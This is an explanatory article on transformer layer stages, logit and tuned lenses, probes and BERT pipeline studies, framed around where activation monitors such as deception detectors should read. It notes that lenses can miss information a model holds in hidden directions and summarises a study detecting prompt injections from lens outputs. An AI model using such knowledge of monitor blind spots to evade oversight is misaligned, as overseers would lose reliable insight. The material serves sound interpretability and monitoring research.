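# Processing Stages Across Transformer Layers and Their Use for Monitoring

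## What a transformer layer does and what would count as a stage

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers, then gives a probability for every possible next token. Small models have about a dozen layers and the largest around a hundred. The layers have much the same design and engineers do not assign them tasks, so whatever division of labour exists emerged during training. Some researchers think the layers form stages. A stage is a run of neighbouring layers that share a job, such as joining word pieces, working out meaning or choosing an output, which the layers before and after them do not have. Others think every layer does roughly the same thing, which is to make a small correction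 to one running prediction.

The dispute affects which layer an activation monitor, a detector that reads the model's internal numbers instead of its text, should read from. If one group of consecutive layers holds a plan and a later group turns it into words, the monitor belongs in the first group and could miss the plan elsewhere. If each layer only refines the previous layer's result, neighbouring layers carry nearly the same information, and the exact choice matters much less.

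### One token's path through the stack

Much of the vocabulary that researchers now use for this path comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). To process the last token of "Miles Davis plays the", the model first looks up the token's embedding, a learned vector that can have thousands of numbers in a large model. The residual stream starts as this embedding. It is the vector at that token's position to which every layer adds its output.

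Each layer then makes two additions. Its attention sublayer consists of several heads that work in parallel. A head scores the current and earlier tokens for relevance, takes a weighted mix of information from their residual streams, and adds the result to the stream of the current token; this is how anything about "Miles Davis" reaches the position of "the". The MLP sublayer (for multilayer perceptron) works on the vector at that one position alone. It passes the vector through a bank of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions, and adds what comes out. In the notation of Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, layer $l$ computes

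$$a_l = \mathrm{Attention}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)), \qquad m_l = \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l + a_l)),$$

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + a_l + m_l,$$

where $h_l$ is the residual stream before the layer and Norm rescales a vector to a standard size. After the last layer the unembedding matrix turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Here "trumpet" should come out near the top.

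Each layer adds its output to the stream, so its whole contribution is the difference $h_{l+1} - h_l$. Whatever an early layer writes stays in the stream until some later layer writes its negative, so layer 40 can use the output of layer 3 directly. Elhage and colleagues calculate that the first 25 layers of a 50-layer model contain a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so a single reading of the stream mixes many signals.

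The plain sum no longer describes every leading model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) presents a design with several parallel streams, written as $X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l)$. The matrix $A_l$ mixes the streams into the layer's input, $C_l$ spreads the layer's output back over them, and $B_l$ mixes the streams with one another. With one stream and all three matrices set to 1, this reduces to the ordinary update. According to Kimi's announcement, the layers of Moonshot's Kimi K3 retrieve earlier representations selectively instead of accumulating them uniformly. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the formula for this, in which the input to a layer is a weighted sum of the embedding and all earlier layer outputs. The weights depend on a learned query belonging to that layer, whereas the ordinary stream weights every earlier layer equally. Layers within one model can also differ in kind. In Kimi K3,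 69 of the 93 layers use one form of attention and 24 use another, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. Most of the evidence on stages comes from models with a single ordinary stream, and it is known to apply to these newer designs only where someone has checked.

### Depth and token position

Computation in a transformer runs along two axes, and words like "early" and "late" can refer to either. Northeastern's *Week 1*, a university course page on interpretability, pictures the model as a grid of states with one column per token, which the layers transform step by step. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the update with both indices, in a simplified form that leaves out normalisation and gives both sublayers the same input:

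$$r_{\ell+1}(t) = r_\ell(t) + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(r_\ell)_t + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(r_\ell(t)).$$

Attention takes $r_\ell$, the states of the whole sequence at that depth, while the MLP takes only $r_\ell(t)$, the state at one token. Information therefore moves up through the layers and from earlier tokens to later ones, but never down. If layer 60 computes a result at one token, later tokens can use it only from layer 61 up. To return it to the lowest layers, the model has to write something out as a token and then process that token. Depth therefore limits the number of consecutive steps before each output token, but a long written answer can chain together far more.

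A layer's output affects the prediction at its own position and, through attention, the computation at later positions. Csordás and colleagues measured these effects separately in Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, on grade-school mathematics problems. To isolate the effect on later positions, they skipped a layer for all tokens up to a chosen point and measured changes only after that point. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had little effect on later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. Yet the second-half layers mattered about as much as the earlier ones for the prediction at the current token. Measuring only the effect on later tokens would therefore make half the model look almost unused. The same distinction applies to plans, which can be early because they appear in a low layer or because they appear many tokens before the model acts on them.

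### The two hypotheses and their history

Iterative refinement began as an explanation for a surprising result in image recognition. Residual networks, which appeared in 2015, update their state by the same kind of sum as a transformer, $h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(h_i)$, with a block of image filters in place of attention and MLP. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) deleted single blocks from trained networks. Removing any layer from a conventional 15-layer network, which has no additive path, reduced accuracy to chance. In a 110-layer residual network, removing almost any block made no noticeable difference, and shuffling blocks raised the error only gradually. Their own explanation was that a residual network acts as an ensemble of paths. A signal can go through each block or around it, so $n$ blocks create $2^n$ paths,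 and deleting one block leaves half of them intact.

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, explained the same robustness differently. They proposed that the first block in a group makes a rough estimate of a set of features, and the following blocks improve the estimate without replacing the features. Losing one block then leaves a slightly worse estimate, which the next block can still use. If so, each block's output should on average equal the group's final output, with a spread that narrows block by block. They ran 5,000 images through a 50-layer network and found this pattern in three of its four groups. In the last group, the blocks underestimated the final values.

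A year later Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave the idea a mathematical form. If a block's update is small, a first-order expansion of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ (the training measure of error) gives

$$\mathcal{L}(h_i + F_i(h_i)) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_i) + F_i(h_i) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_i}.$$

The loss falls when $F_i(h_i)$ points against the gradient, so training pushes each block to make a small update that reduces the loss. They measured the angle between update and gradient, and found that on average the updates in every block pointed in a direction that reduces the loss, most clearly in the higher blocks. For a transformer trained to predict the next token, the hypothesis is that each layer shifts the token's vector towards a better next-token prediction. The strict version of this hypothesis fits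 a transformer less well than an image classifier, because a layer may also write information that only later tokens use, and that update need not improve the prediction at the current position.

The idea of stages grew out of work on specialised components. Elhage and colleagues found "induction heads" in small models, which raise the probability of B when a text contains A followed by B and later A again. They form only in models with at least two attention layers, because a head in an earlier layer must first mark each token with the token before it. The induction head then uses that mark to find the token that followed A. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) contrasted this "circuit" view with iterative inference and proposed four stages for the whole stack. A stage exists only if neighbouring layers share a function, whereas specialised heads could be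 scattered across all depths.

*Is One Layer Enough?* (Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026) calls the two hypotheses "non-competing", and the early image work already combined them. In Greff and colleagues' account, blocks within a group refine a representation, and the level of representation changes between groups. But those groups came from the network's design, which changes the dimensions of the representation at fixed points. An ordinary transformer keeps the same width throughout, so any boundary between stages has to come from training. Of the networks Jastrzębski and colleagues studied, the closest to a transformer has ten blocks and a representation that stays the same size. Its first few blocks, especially the very first, changed the representation heavily, and deleting them ruined accuracy. The higher blocks did more of the refining; they made small corrections, and deleting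 any one of them usually had little effect.

Transformers can show the same mixture. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) describes models trained on synthetic data with fully known statistics. Early in training, only the lowest layers are active, and they use local word statistics. Later in training, the deepest hidden structure of the data appears in the middle of the stack, and the second half progressively refines the prediction. In a looser illustration on Northeastern's page, applying the unembedding to intermediate layers (the "logit lens") for the Miles Davis sentence yields "thing", "jazz", "horn", "horn", "trumpet". This sequence alone cannot decide between the hypotheses, because it could come from layers gradually improving one guess or from one run of layers retrieving facts about Davis and another converting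 them into a word.

### Four tests of a stage

A run of layers earns the name of a discrete stage to the extent that it passes four tests.

| Test | What a stage predicts | What pure refinement predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp boundary | Layer behaviour changes abruptly between neighbours | Behaviour drifts gradually with depth |
| Distinct function | Disabling the run removes a particular ability | Disabling any layer makes the prediction a little worse |
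| Dependence on order | Moving layers across the boundary does heavy damage | Layers can trade places at little cost |
| Recurrence | The same division appears for other inputs and models | Any apparent division varies from case to case |

Researchers often use three measures when they apply these tests. Entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, measures how spread out a prediction is. It is zero when all the probability is on one token and highest when every token is equally likely. KL divergence, $\sum_i p_i \log (p_i/q_i)$, measures how far a prediction $q$ is from a reference $p$, such as how far an intermediate layer's prediction is from the final one. It is zero when the two match. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two layers' activations over the same set of inputs, and is close to 1 when inputs with similar activations in one layer also have similar activations in the other. But Rezaei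 Balef and colleagues note that CKA can drop when a layer only stretches some dimensions, even though the vectors still point in similar directions.

A study can overstate the boundaries between stages or miss them. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) divides eight models into three phases that take up on average 20, 59 and 21 percent of the depth. But the layer-by-layer scores fit simple single-peaked curves well, and one can place two breakpoints on a smooth curve too. One can also miss a boundary by taking similarity between neighbouring layers as proof of refinement. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in masked words over many passes, and reports a mean similarity of 0.93 between hidden states across layers. This is consistent with refinement, but some of the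 similarity arises because each state in the residual stream contains the whole of the previous one. A small addition to that state can still carry a new kind of information.

Intervention gives stronger evidence of function. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, switched off the mixing between the four streams of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Doing so in layers 22–42 raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 1.9 percent, while doing so in layers 0–21 raised it by 41 percent. The model thus depends on exchange between streams much more in the lower half than in the upper half, although comparing two halves does not locate a stage boundary. Weak effects call for more caution than strong ones because later layers can make up for a missing one, as Rezaei Balef and colleagues stress. A harmless deletion therefore does not prove that the deleted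 layer did nothing.

Swapping layers is informative mainly when it does damage. If layers make only small updates, swapping two of them changes little, because a layer that receives a slightly altered input produces nearly the same output. Two specialised layers can also be swapped safely if neither depends on the other. Tolerance of swapping therefore fits both hypotheses, whereas heavy damage counts against pure refinement. The image experiments could not fully test this, because Veit and colleagues swapped only blocks of matching dimensions and so never moved one across a change of dimensions. In transformers, any two layers can be swapped because they all have the same input and output dimensions.

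In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) studied four models that run the same block of layers several times. In many cases, each pass went through a sequence of stages like that of an ordinary model, so the computation was both staged and iterative. One model, Huginn-0125, matched no known pattern, which they attribute to its repeated normalisation of the residual stream. Rezaei Balef and colleagues found similar but less pronounced stages in six models for tabular data. These models were also more sensitive to layer swaps than language models are.

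Comparing models of different sizes also requires a common scale, usually relative depth, which is a layer's position as a percentage of the stack. Csordás and colleagues support this choice with linear maps they fitted between a shallow and a deep Qwen model, where layers at the same relative depth matched best. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* finds instead that as models get deeper, the first and last phases keep a roughly constant number of layers while the middle phase grows. If that holds generally, a layer 15 percent of the way up could belong to the first phase in a shallow model and to the middle phase in a much deeper one.

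## Reading the model's prediction after each layer

The unembedding normally runs once, after the last layer. Because the residual stream has the same width at every depth, a researcher can also apply the unembedding after layer 5 or layer 20 to see which token the model would rank highest if it stopped there. Repeating this at every layer gives a sequence of predictions. The sequence should approach the final answer in small steps if the layers only refine a guess, but it should show a qualitative change at some depth if they form stages.

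### The logit lens

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced this technique in 2020, in a post titled *interpreting GPT*, and named it the logit lens ("logit" is the usual term for a token's score before the softmax). Write $F_k(h_k)$ for everything that layer $k$ adds to the stream and $W_U$ for the unembedding. In a model whose last layer is $L$,

$$\text{final scores} = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell}^{L} F_k(h_k)\Big), \qquad \mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell).$$

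The lens drops the updates that the remaining layers would have made, and a softmax then turns its scores into probabilities as usual.

nostalgebraist applied it to the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers, on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. Very early layers often gave nonsense, or words that merely suited the grammar and register. By the middle layers the eventual top token was usually among the leading candidates, and the later layers mostly adjusted the ranking. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", for instance, an early reading completed the word as "autoreceptor" before the prediction settled on "autoregressive". Measured by KL divergence to the final output, the first layer made one large jump and the other layers closed the remaining gap smoothly. The post concluded that GPT-2 converts its input into a rough prediction almost at once and then refines it.

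One case in the same post fits this account poorly. In a passage that repeats the words "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word ranked low until the last few layers. nostalgebraist found that the stream at the position of the first "plasma" preserved the word unusually well, so the top layers may have copied it from there. Before those layers, the lens showed no sign at the second position that the answer was available.

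The transformer's design does not guarantee readable results. A model could rotate its vectors arbitrarily at every layer and perform exactly the same computation, but the lens would show only noise. nostalgebraist argues that GPT-2 does not do this because additive layers make it easy to leave the stream's coordinates unchanged, and because weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours spreading a change over many layers. If so, smooth change would partly reflect how engineers train these models, regardless of what the layers compute.

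### A worked example

Suppose a model has four layers and a vocabulary of three words, "same", "horn" and "trumpet". This example leaves out normalisation. Given the text "Miles Davis plays the", the scores for the three words after layer 1 are 2, 1 and 0. The softmax raises $e$ to each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides each result by their total, 11.11. "Same" therefore gets a probability of 0.665. The table gives the results for all four layers, using base-2 logarithms so that entropy and KL divergence are in bits.

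| After layer | Scores | "same" | "horn" | "trumpet" | Entropy | KL divergence to final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 1.20 | 2.96 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.58 | 1.19 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 2 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 | 1.20 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0, 1, 4 | 0.017 | 0.047 | 0.936 | 0.40 | 0 |

For layer 3, the KL divergence is

$$0.017\log_2\tfrac{0.017}{0.090} + 0.047\log_2\tfrac{0.047}{0.245} + 0.936\log_2\tfrac{0.936}{0.665} \approx -0.04 - 0.11 + 0.46 = 0.31.$$

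Entropy is the same after layers 1 and 3, although the favoured word has changed. The KL divergence falls at every step, which looks like typical refinement.

A model that refines one guess step by step could produce this table, but so could a model in which layer 1 has already identified the trumpet. This second model stores the result in a direction of the residual stream that has zero weight in the unembedding, and layers 2 to 4 only move it into directions that affect the scores. The lens returns identical numbers for both models, but a monitor with the right detector could find the answer at layer 1 only in the second. Real unembeddings may have no direction with exactly zero weight, but a concept can still affect the scores too weakly to reach the top ranks. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, warns that information the model relies on later may never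 appear as a top-ranked token.

### The tuned lens

Another problem with the logit lens is that it hardly works on some models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, applied it to BLOOM, an open multilingual model, and to OPT-125M, a small model from Meta. In more than half the layers of each, the top prediction was often the token the model had just read. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, another open model, the predictions made no sense before layer 21.

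Belrose and colleagues also measured a systematic bias in the lens. If the lens were unbiased, the probability it assigns to each token, averaged over a large body of text, would match the average at the model's output. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence in most layers. For comparison, the averages of a small and a large Pythia model differ by only 0.0068 bits. They argue that such a biased sequence of predictions cannot represent a belief that is updated on evidence, because a rational belief does not change in a predictable direction.

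They trace the trouble to two assumptions in the logit lens. It replaces the remaining updates with zero, but those updates may have a non-zero average on which the final layer depends. It also assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates, whereas the statistics of the residual stream drift further apart the more layers lie between two readings. The tuned lens adds a learned correction for each problem:

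$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

The vector $b_\ell$ stands in for the missing average, and the matrix $A_\ell$ translates the coordinates of layer $\ell$ into those of the last layer. A linear map plus a constant is an affine map, and each layer gets its own. Training leaves the model untouched and chooses $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{final}} \,\|\, p_{\text{lens},\ell}\big)\big],$$

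the average KL divergence between the model's final prediction and the lens's prediction at that layer. A full set of lenses takes less than an hour on one machine with eight graphics processors.

The correction greatly reduced the bias and gave lower perplexity than the logit lens across the models tested, which had up to 20 billion parameters. It also produced usable readings from BLOOM and GPT-Neo. With few exceptions, perplexity fell from each layer to the next, and Belrose and colleagues interpret the sequence as iterative inference.

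### Common words in the first layers

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, used tuned lenses to see which words appear in these intermediate predictions. They studied four open models (GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B) and sorted each model's vocabulary into four buckets by frequency in English Wikipedia. The ten most common tokens make up about a quarter of the text, the next 90 make up 16–20 percent, the next 900 make up 16–21 percent, and the remaining tens of thousands make up 35–40 percent. They gave the models Wikipedia passages cut off at random points and recorded the top-ranked token after every layer.

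In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75 percent of the first layer's top tokens were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Later layers replaced about 80 percent of these early guesses. When the first layer's top token came from the rarest group instead, they replaced it almost every time. Gupta and colleagues named this pattern "Guess-then-Refine". They attribute it to the first layers not having gathered enough context to predict anything specific, so the best available guess is a word that is common everywhere. *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* (2022) supports the statistical reasoning. It points out that a model without any context does best by predicting each word according to its overall frequency, and that a constant added to the output scores is enough to encode those frequencies.

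The tuned lens includes such a constant, $b_\ell$. A lens that ignored the residual stream could still reduce its training loss by always predicting the average output, and its top token would then always be the most common one. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) reports something close to this in a Claude model. In roughly the first third of the layers, the learned matrix was close to the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged. Without the learned constant, the tuned lens gave nearly the same readings as the logit lens, so its advantage at those depths came from a term that is the same for every input.

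Gupta and colleagues anticipated this objection and offer three replies. First, the average probability the lens gives each token in the early layers matches the average at the output, so they conclude that the lens does not inflate common words. This check is weak, because a lens that always predicted the average output would also pass it. Second, they argue that a biased training procedure should produce common words at every layer, whereas these words dominate only the early ones. But a lens would rely on its constant term only where the residual stream contains little other useful information, which is most likely in the early layers.

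Their best reply is an experiment in which they retrained the lens for Pythia-6.9B with the token "the" weighted 1,000 times less in the training loss, so that it counted about as much as a far rarer word. "The" remained the second most frequent top prediction in the early layers. If the training loss alone had put it there, it should have dropped sharply. But they tested only this one token. The constant is also a vector in the residual stream and can't be set separately for each word, so a constant that raises "a" and "of" may also raise "the".

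The logit lens, which has no trained constant, gives the opposite result, with rare tokens dominating the early layers. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens's known failure at early layers. The rarest bucket is also by far the largest, so noisy predictions would mostly fall into it. The evidence supports the modest conclusion that a linear map can extract few specific predictions from the first layers. It remains unclear whether the model itself predicts "the" at that point or the trained lens supplies it when it can't extract anything more specific.

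### Multiple-choice questions and a patching test

A stronger hint of stages comes from tasks with a fixed set of answers. Gupta and colleagues gave the models four solved examples and then a new question from one of four tasks. The tasks were MMLU, a collection of exam questions answered with A, B, C or D; SST, a set of film-review sentences labeled "positive" or "negative"; and two others on logical inference and paraphrase. The valid options rose to the top of the tuned-lens ranking over the first half of the layers, then stayed there through the second half while their order changed. For MMLU, the top-ranked letter kept changing, with some preference for A in the middle layers. For SST, "positive" led on average until the last layer.

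To test this without a lens, they used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. They took the residual stream at the position where Pythia-6.9B was about to answer an SST question and inserted it at the same layer and position while the model answered an MMLU question. When they patched an early layer, the model still answered with one of the letters A to D. When they patched a layer beyond a transition point, it answered "positive" or "negative", neither of which is a valid answer to an MMLU question. The other models behaved similarly.

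The early result makes sense because attention can still retrieve the MMLU question and its examples from the preceding tokens. After the transition, the layers no longer replace the set of options already present at the answer position. This is causal evidence that processing divides into stages by depth. The division may not be sharp, because the model outputs a single word, and even a gradual shift in the scores produces a sudden switch at the layer where one word overtakes another. The experiment also counted only whether the output belonged to a set of options, not whether it was correct. It therefore shows the layer at which the kind of answer is fixed, but gives little evidence about whether the later layers compare the options.

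The patching results also provide a check on the tuned lens. Gupta and colleagues used the lens to define a transition layer, the first at which the top-ranked tokens are exactly the valid options. For GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B, this layer agreed with the switch in the patching experiment. For Llama3-8B, the lens placed the transition too late because the word "neutral", which is not an SST option, stayed near the top, and a lower-case letter sometimes displaced one of the MMLU options.

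### Function words, content words and the first token of an answer

The layer at which the final answer first reaches the top rank also varies from token to token. Gupta and colleagues ran 100,000 passages per model for each part of speech. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, both with 32 layers, determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank at about layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. At layer 10, the lens's top token matched the model's final choice almost twice as often for function words and punctuation as for content words.

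Part of this gap follows from the frequency result. If a lens predicts "the" at most positions, it will be right at an early layer whenever the answer is "the". Gupta and colleagues therefore also recorded the layer from which the token stayed above each rank threshold, and found the same order of word classes. This rules out guesses that appear briefly and vanish as the explanation, but not a default guess that stays in place because no other token displaces it.

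Word frequency is a weaker explanation for the pattern in factual answers. When Pythia-6.9B answered correctly, a single-token answer first became the top prediction at about layer 15, and the first token of a longer answer at about layer 25. Within three-token answers, the first token emerged at about layer 27, the second at about layer 20 and the third at about layer 12. Once the model has written "New York", "City" is an easy continuation. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the first token needs more layers because the model has to anticipate the rest of the answer. In wrong answers, later tokens still generally needed fewer layers, but the first token of a long answer no longer needed more than a single-token answer. The evidence for anticipation therefore comes only from correct answers, and a rank curve cannot show whether the first token requires anticipation or is simply harder to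 retrieve.

If depth depends on the token in this way, a boundary between stages may fall at different layers for different predictions, and averaging over many tokens would blur it.

### What a smooth curve can establish

A steady approach to the final output is weaker evidence for refinement than it looks. The KL divergence has to reach zero at the last layer whatever the earlier layers do. Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, a lens trained on layer 20 can use most of what was available at layer 19, plus whatever layer 19 added. Lens predictions should therefore usually improve with depth, even if the layers do quite different jobs. The same pattern appears in recurrent models. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, trained tuned lenses on Mamba and RWKV, which also add each layer's output to a running stream,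 and again found that perplexity fell steadily with depth.

Averages can also hide jumps. If every token's prediction changed abruptly at a single layer, but the layer differed between tokens, the average would still rise gradually. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports measurements on a 12-layer model, where the tuned lens's top prediction was the correct next token 9.0 percent of the time after the first layer, 12.6 percent after the fifth, 34.9 percent after the tenth and 39.0 percent after the last. This average never falls, and it rises fastest between the fifth and tenth layers, but it hides losses on individual tokens. The correct token was the top prediction at some depth in 47 percent of cases, compared with 39 percent at the output, so in at least 8 percent of cases the later layers moved away from a correct prediction.

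Other experiments have found the same loss of accuracy. Belrose and colleagues gave BLOOM and two GPT-Neo models prompts with wrongly solved examples. Accuracy peaked at an early layer and then fell to chance at the output. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tested models on sequences from a hidden Markov model, a random process whose correct next-token probabilities are known. The tuned lens came closest to these probabilities in the early-to-middle layers. Later layers moved the prediction slightly away, perhaps because they applied patterns learned from ordinary text. In these cases, the predictions still converge on the model's output, but that output is not always more accurate than the earlier predictions.

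Jastrzębski and colleagues tested iterative refinement more directly in image networks by checking whether each layer's update reduces the loss, and Belrose and colleagues repeated the measurement on Pythia-6.9B. At every layer, the update pointed against the gradient at least 95 percent of the time, far more often than expected by chance. But the cosine similarity between the update and the gradient never exceeded 0.05 in absolute value. Squaring the cosine shows that at most 0.25 percent of an update's squared length lies along the gradient. To a first approximation, the rest of the update does not affect the loss. The result confirms that layers refine the prediction, but they could also be doing a lot of other work.

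### Skipped steps and causal checks

A trained lens can also hide intermediate steps. Anthropic's researchers gave a Claude model a prompt whose answer, "red", depends on first identifying the planet Mars. The J-lens, a readout of the words an activation makes the model more likely to say now or later, gave "color", "Mars" and "red" at successive depths. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but only in the upper layers. The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onward, and "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks in some layers. Across six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, the tuned lens recovered fewer of those concepts than either the J-lens or the logit lens. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) summarises the criticism that the tuned lens's training objective is correlational rather than causal.

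Belrose and colleagues trained the lens to match the model's own output instead of the true next word, so that training would not reward it for learning facts that the model has not learned. But the output also reflects conclusions that the model reaches only in later layers, and a lens may learn to predict these from early clues. It can therefore give "red" at a layer where the model has so far computed only that the answer will be a colour.

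Causal tests reduce this worry somewhat. In Pythia-410M, Belrose and colleagues found the directions in the residual stream that most affected the tuned lens, erased them one at a time and measured the change in the model's output. At layer 18 of 24, a direction's effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction they found had a large effect on the lens but little on the model. The lens therefore uses features that the model also uses. However, even directions that barely affected the lens had some effect on the model. In a separate test on Pythia-160M, they replaced the ten most influential directions with values from other text. The change in the lens's prediction resembled the change in the model's output more closely at later layers, and somewhat more closely for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. This evidence is therefore weakest in the early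 layers, on which the claim about common words most depends.

The better lens also depends on the purpose. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) used both to choose a layer for steering, which means adding a vector to the stream to change the output. In Gemma-2-2B, the logit lens led to the best or nearly the best layer for four of five question types, and the tuned lens did so for only one. On analogies, the layer chosen with the tuned lens was three below the best one, and steering there had 8 percent of the best layer's effect. Apparently, a trained map can extract a prediction from a layer before the information is in a form that lets an added vector control the output.

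A lens can help detect anomalies even if it misrepresents the model's computation, because the sequence of predictions may still be unusual. Belrose and colleagues tested this with prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in a model's input. They fitted anomaly detectors to the tuned-lens predictions of Pythia-12B on normal prompts for nine tasks, then tested them on prompts with an added instruction to print a wrong answer. On five tasks, the detectors separated normal from attacked prompts perfectly or almost perfectly. A simpler detector that used the activations of a single middle layer was just as good on those five tasks, better on two others and worse on one.

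## Which information probes find at each depth

A lens turns activations into words, so it can miss a property the model has computed if that property does not yet favour any particular word. A probe can detect such properties directly. Researchers pick a property, such as whether a verb is in the past tense, collect labelled examples, and train a simple classifier to predict the property from one layer's activations. Many activation monitors, including deception detectors, are probes of this kind. Training a probe at every layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth. If the layers divide into stages, the curves for different kinds of information should change at different depths.

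### Training and scoring a probe

A linear probe computes one score for each possible label. In the notation of *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), the scores are $Wh + b$, where $h$ is the activation vector. Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$ and leaves the language model unchanged. Researchers train a separate probe for each layer and test it on held-out examples.

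Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, used a version with an exact solution. The matrix $X$ has one row of activations per training word, and $Y$ has a 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. The weights are then

$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y,$$

where $\lambda$ penalises large weights and so makes it harder for the probe to memorise its examples. They also trained a small neural network on the same activations. If the network can read a property that the linear probe cannot, the layer holds the information in a non-linear form.

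A peak in probe accuracy across layers marks where this type of probe can extract the property most easily. The model may have computed the property earlier, in a form that the probe decodes less well. Across all tokens, a layer can't contain more information about a sentence than the sentence itself does. Layers can only move information between tokens and make it easier or harder to extract.

### The BERT pipeline

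The best-known result of this kind concerns BERT, a Google model that predicts masked words from the text on both sides of them. Older language software often worked as a pipeline: it identified parts of speech, then sentence structure, then names, then who did what to whom, and finally which expressions referred to the same thing. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) asked whether BERT's layers follow the same order.

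They trained probes on eight labelling tasks. Each probe received activations only for the words it had to label, so anything it knew about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT. Their first measure gave the probe a weighted mix of all layers and let training choose the weights. The average layer under these weights is the "centre of gravity". For the second measure, they trained a series of probes. The first had only the word embeddings (layer 0), the next had layers 0 and 1, and so on. If $\Delta^{(\ell)}$ is the improvement in score from adding layer $\ell$, the "expected layer" is

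$$\bar{E}_\Delta = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,\Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta^{(\ell)}}.$$

Suppose a probe scores 80 with the embeddings alone, and 86, 89 and 90 as the first three layers are added one at a time. The improvements are 6, 3 and 1, so the expected layer is $(1\cdot 6 + 2\cdot 3 + 3\cdot 1)/10 = 1.5$.

In the 24-layer version of BERT, probes found parts of speech at the shallowest depth, followed by phrases, grammatical links between words, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Probes of the 12-layer version found roughly the same order at similar relative depths.

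Even these results did not suggest sharply separated stages. Syntactic information was concentrated in a few layers, but semantic information was generally spread across the network. Some sentences also departed from the usual order. In a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place. They relabelled it as an organisation (the sports team) only after the semantic-role probe had identified it as the thing being "smoked".

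### Disputes over the order

Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the findings but proposed that some tasks might require more layers simply because they involve words that are further apart. They sorted the examples for seven tasks by the number of tokens between the first and last word involved. At every distance, grammatical links had a lower expected layer than names, but the order reversed when they compared long-distance links with short names. By varying the mix of distances, they could obtain 196 rankings of the seven tasks. This is a small fraction of the 5,040 possible rankings, so the type of task still matters, but a ranking from one dataset is not very informative unless it controls for distance.

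A statistical re-analysis by Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, found that the expected layer correlated strongly with a task's place in the classical pipeline (r = 0.93), but the centre of gravity did so only weakly (r = 0.32, which could easily be due to chance). The expected layer is also a flawed measure of location. A task that improves equally at all 24 layers has an expected layer of 12.5, although nothing special happens in the middle, while a syntactic task that improves mainly in the first few layers gets a lower number. The pipeline order could therefore reflect how widely each task's information is spread, and Niu and colleagues found that information for later tasks was more dispersed. For every task, the largest single improvement came within the first four layers.

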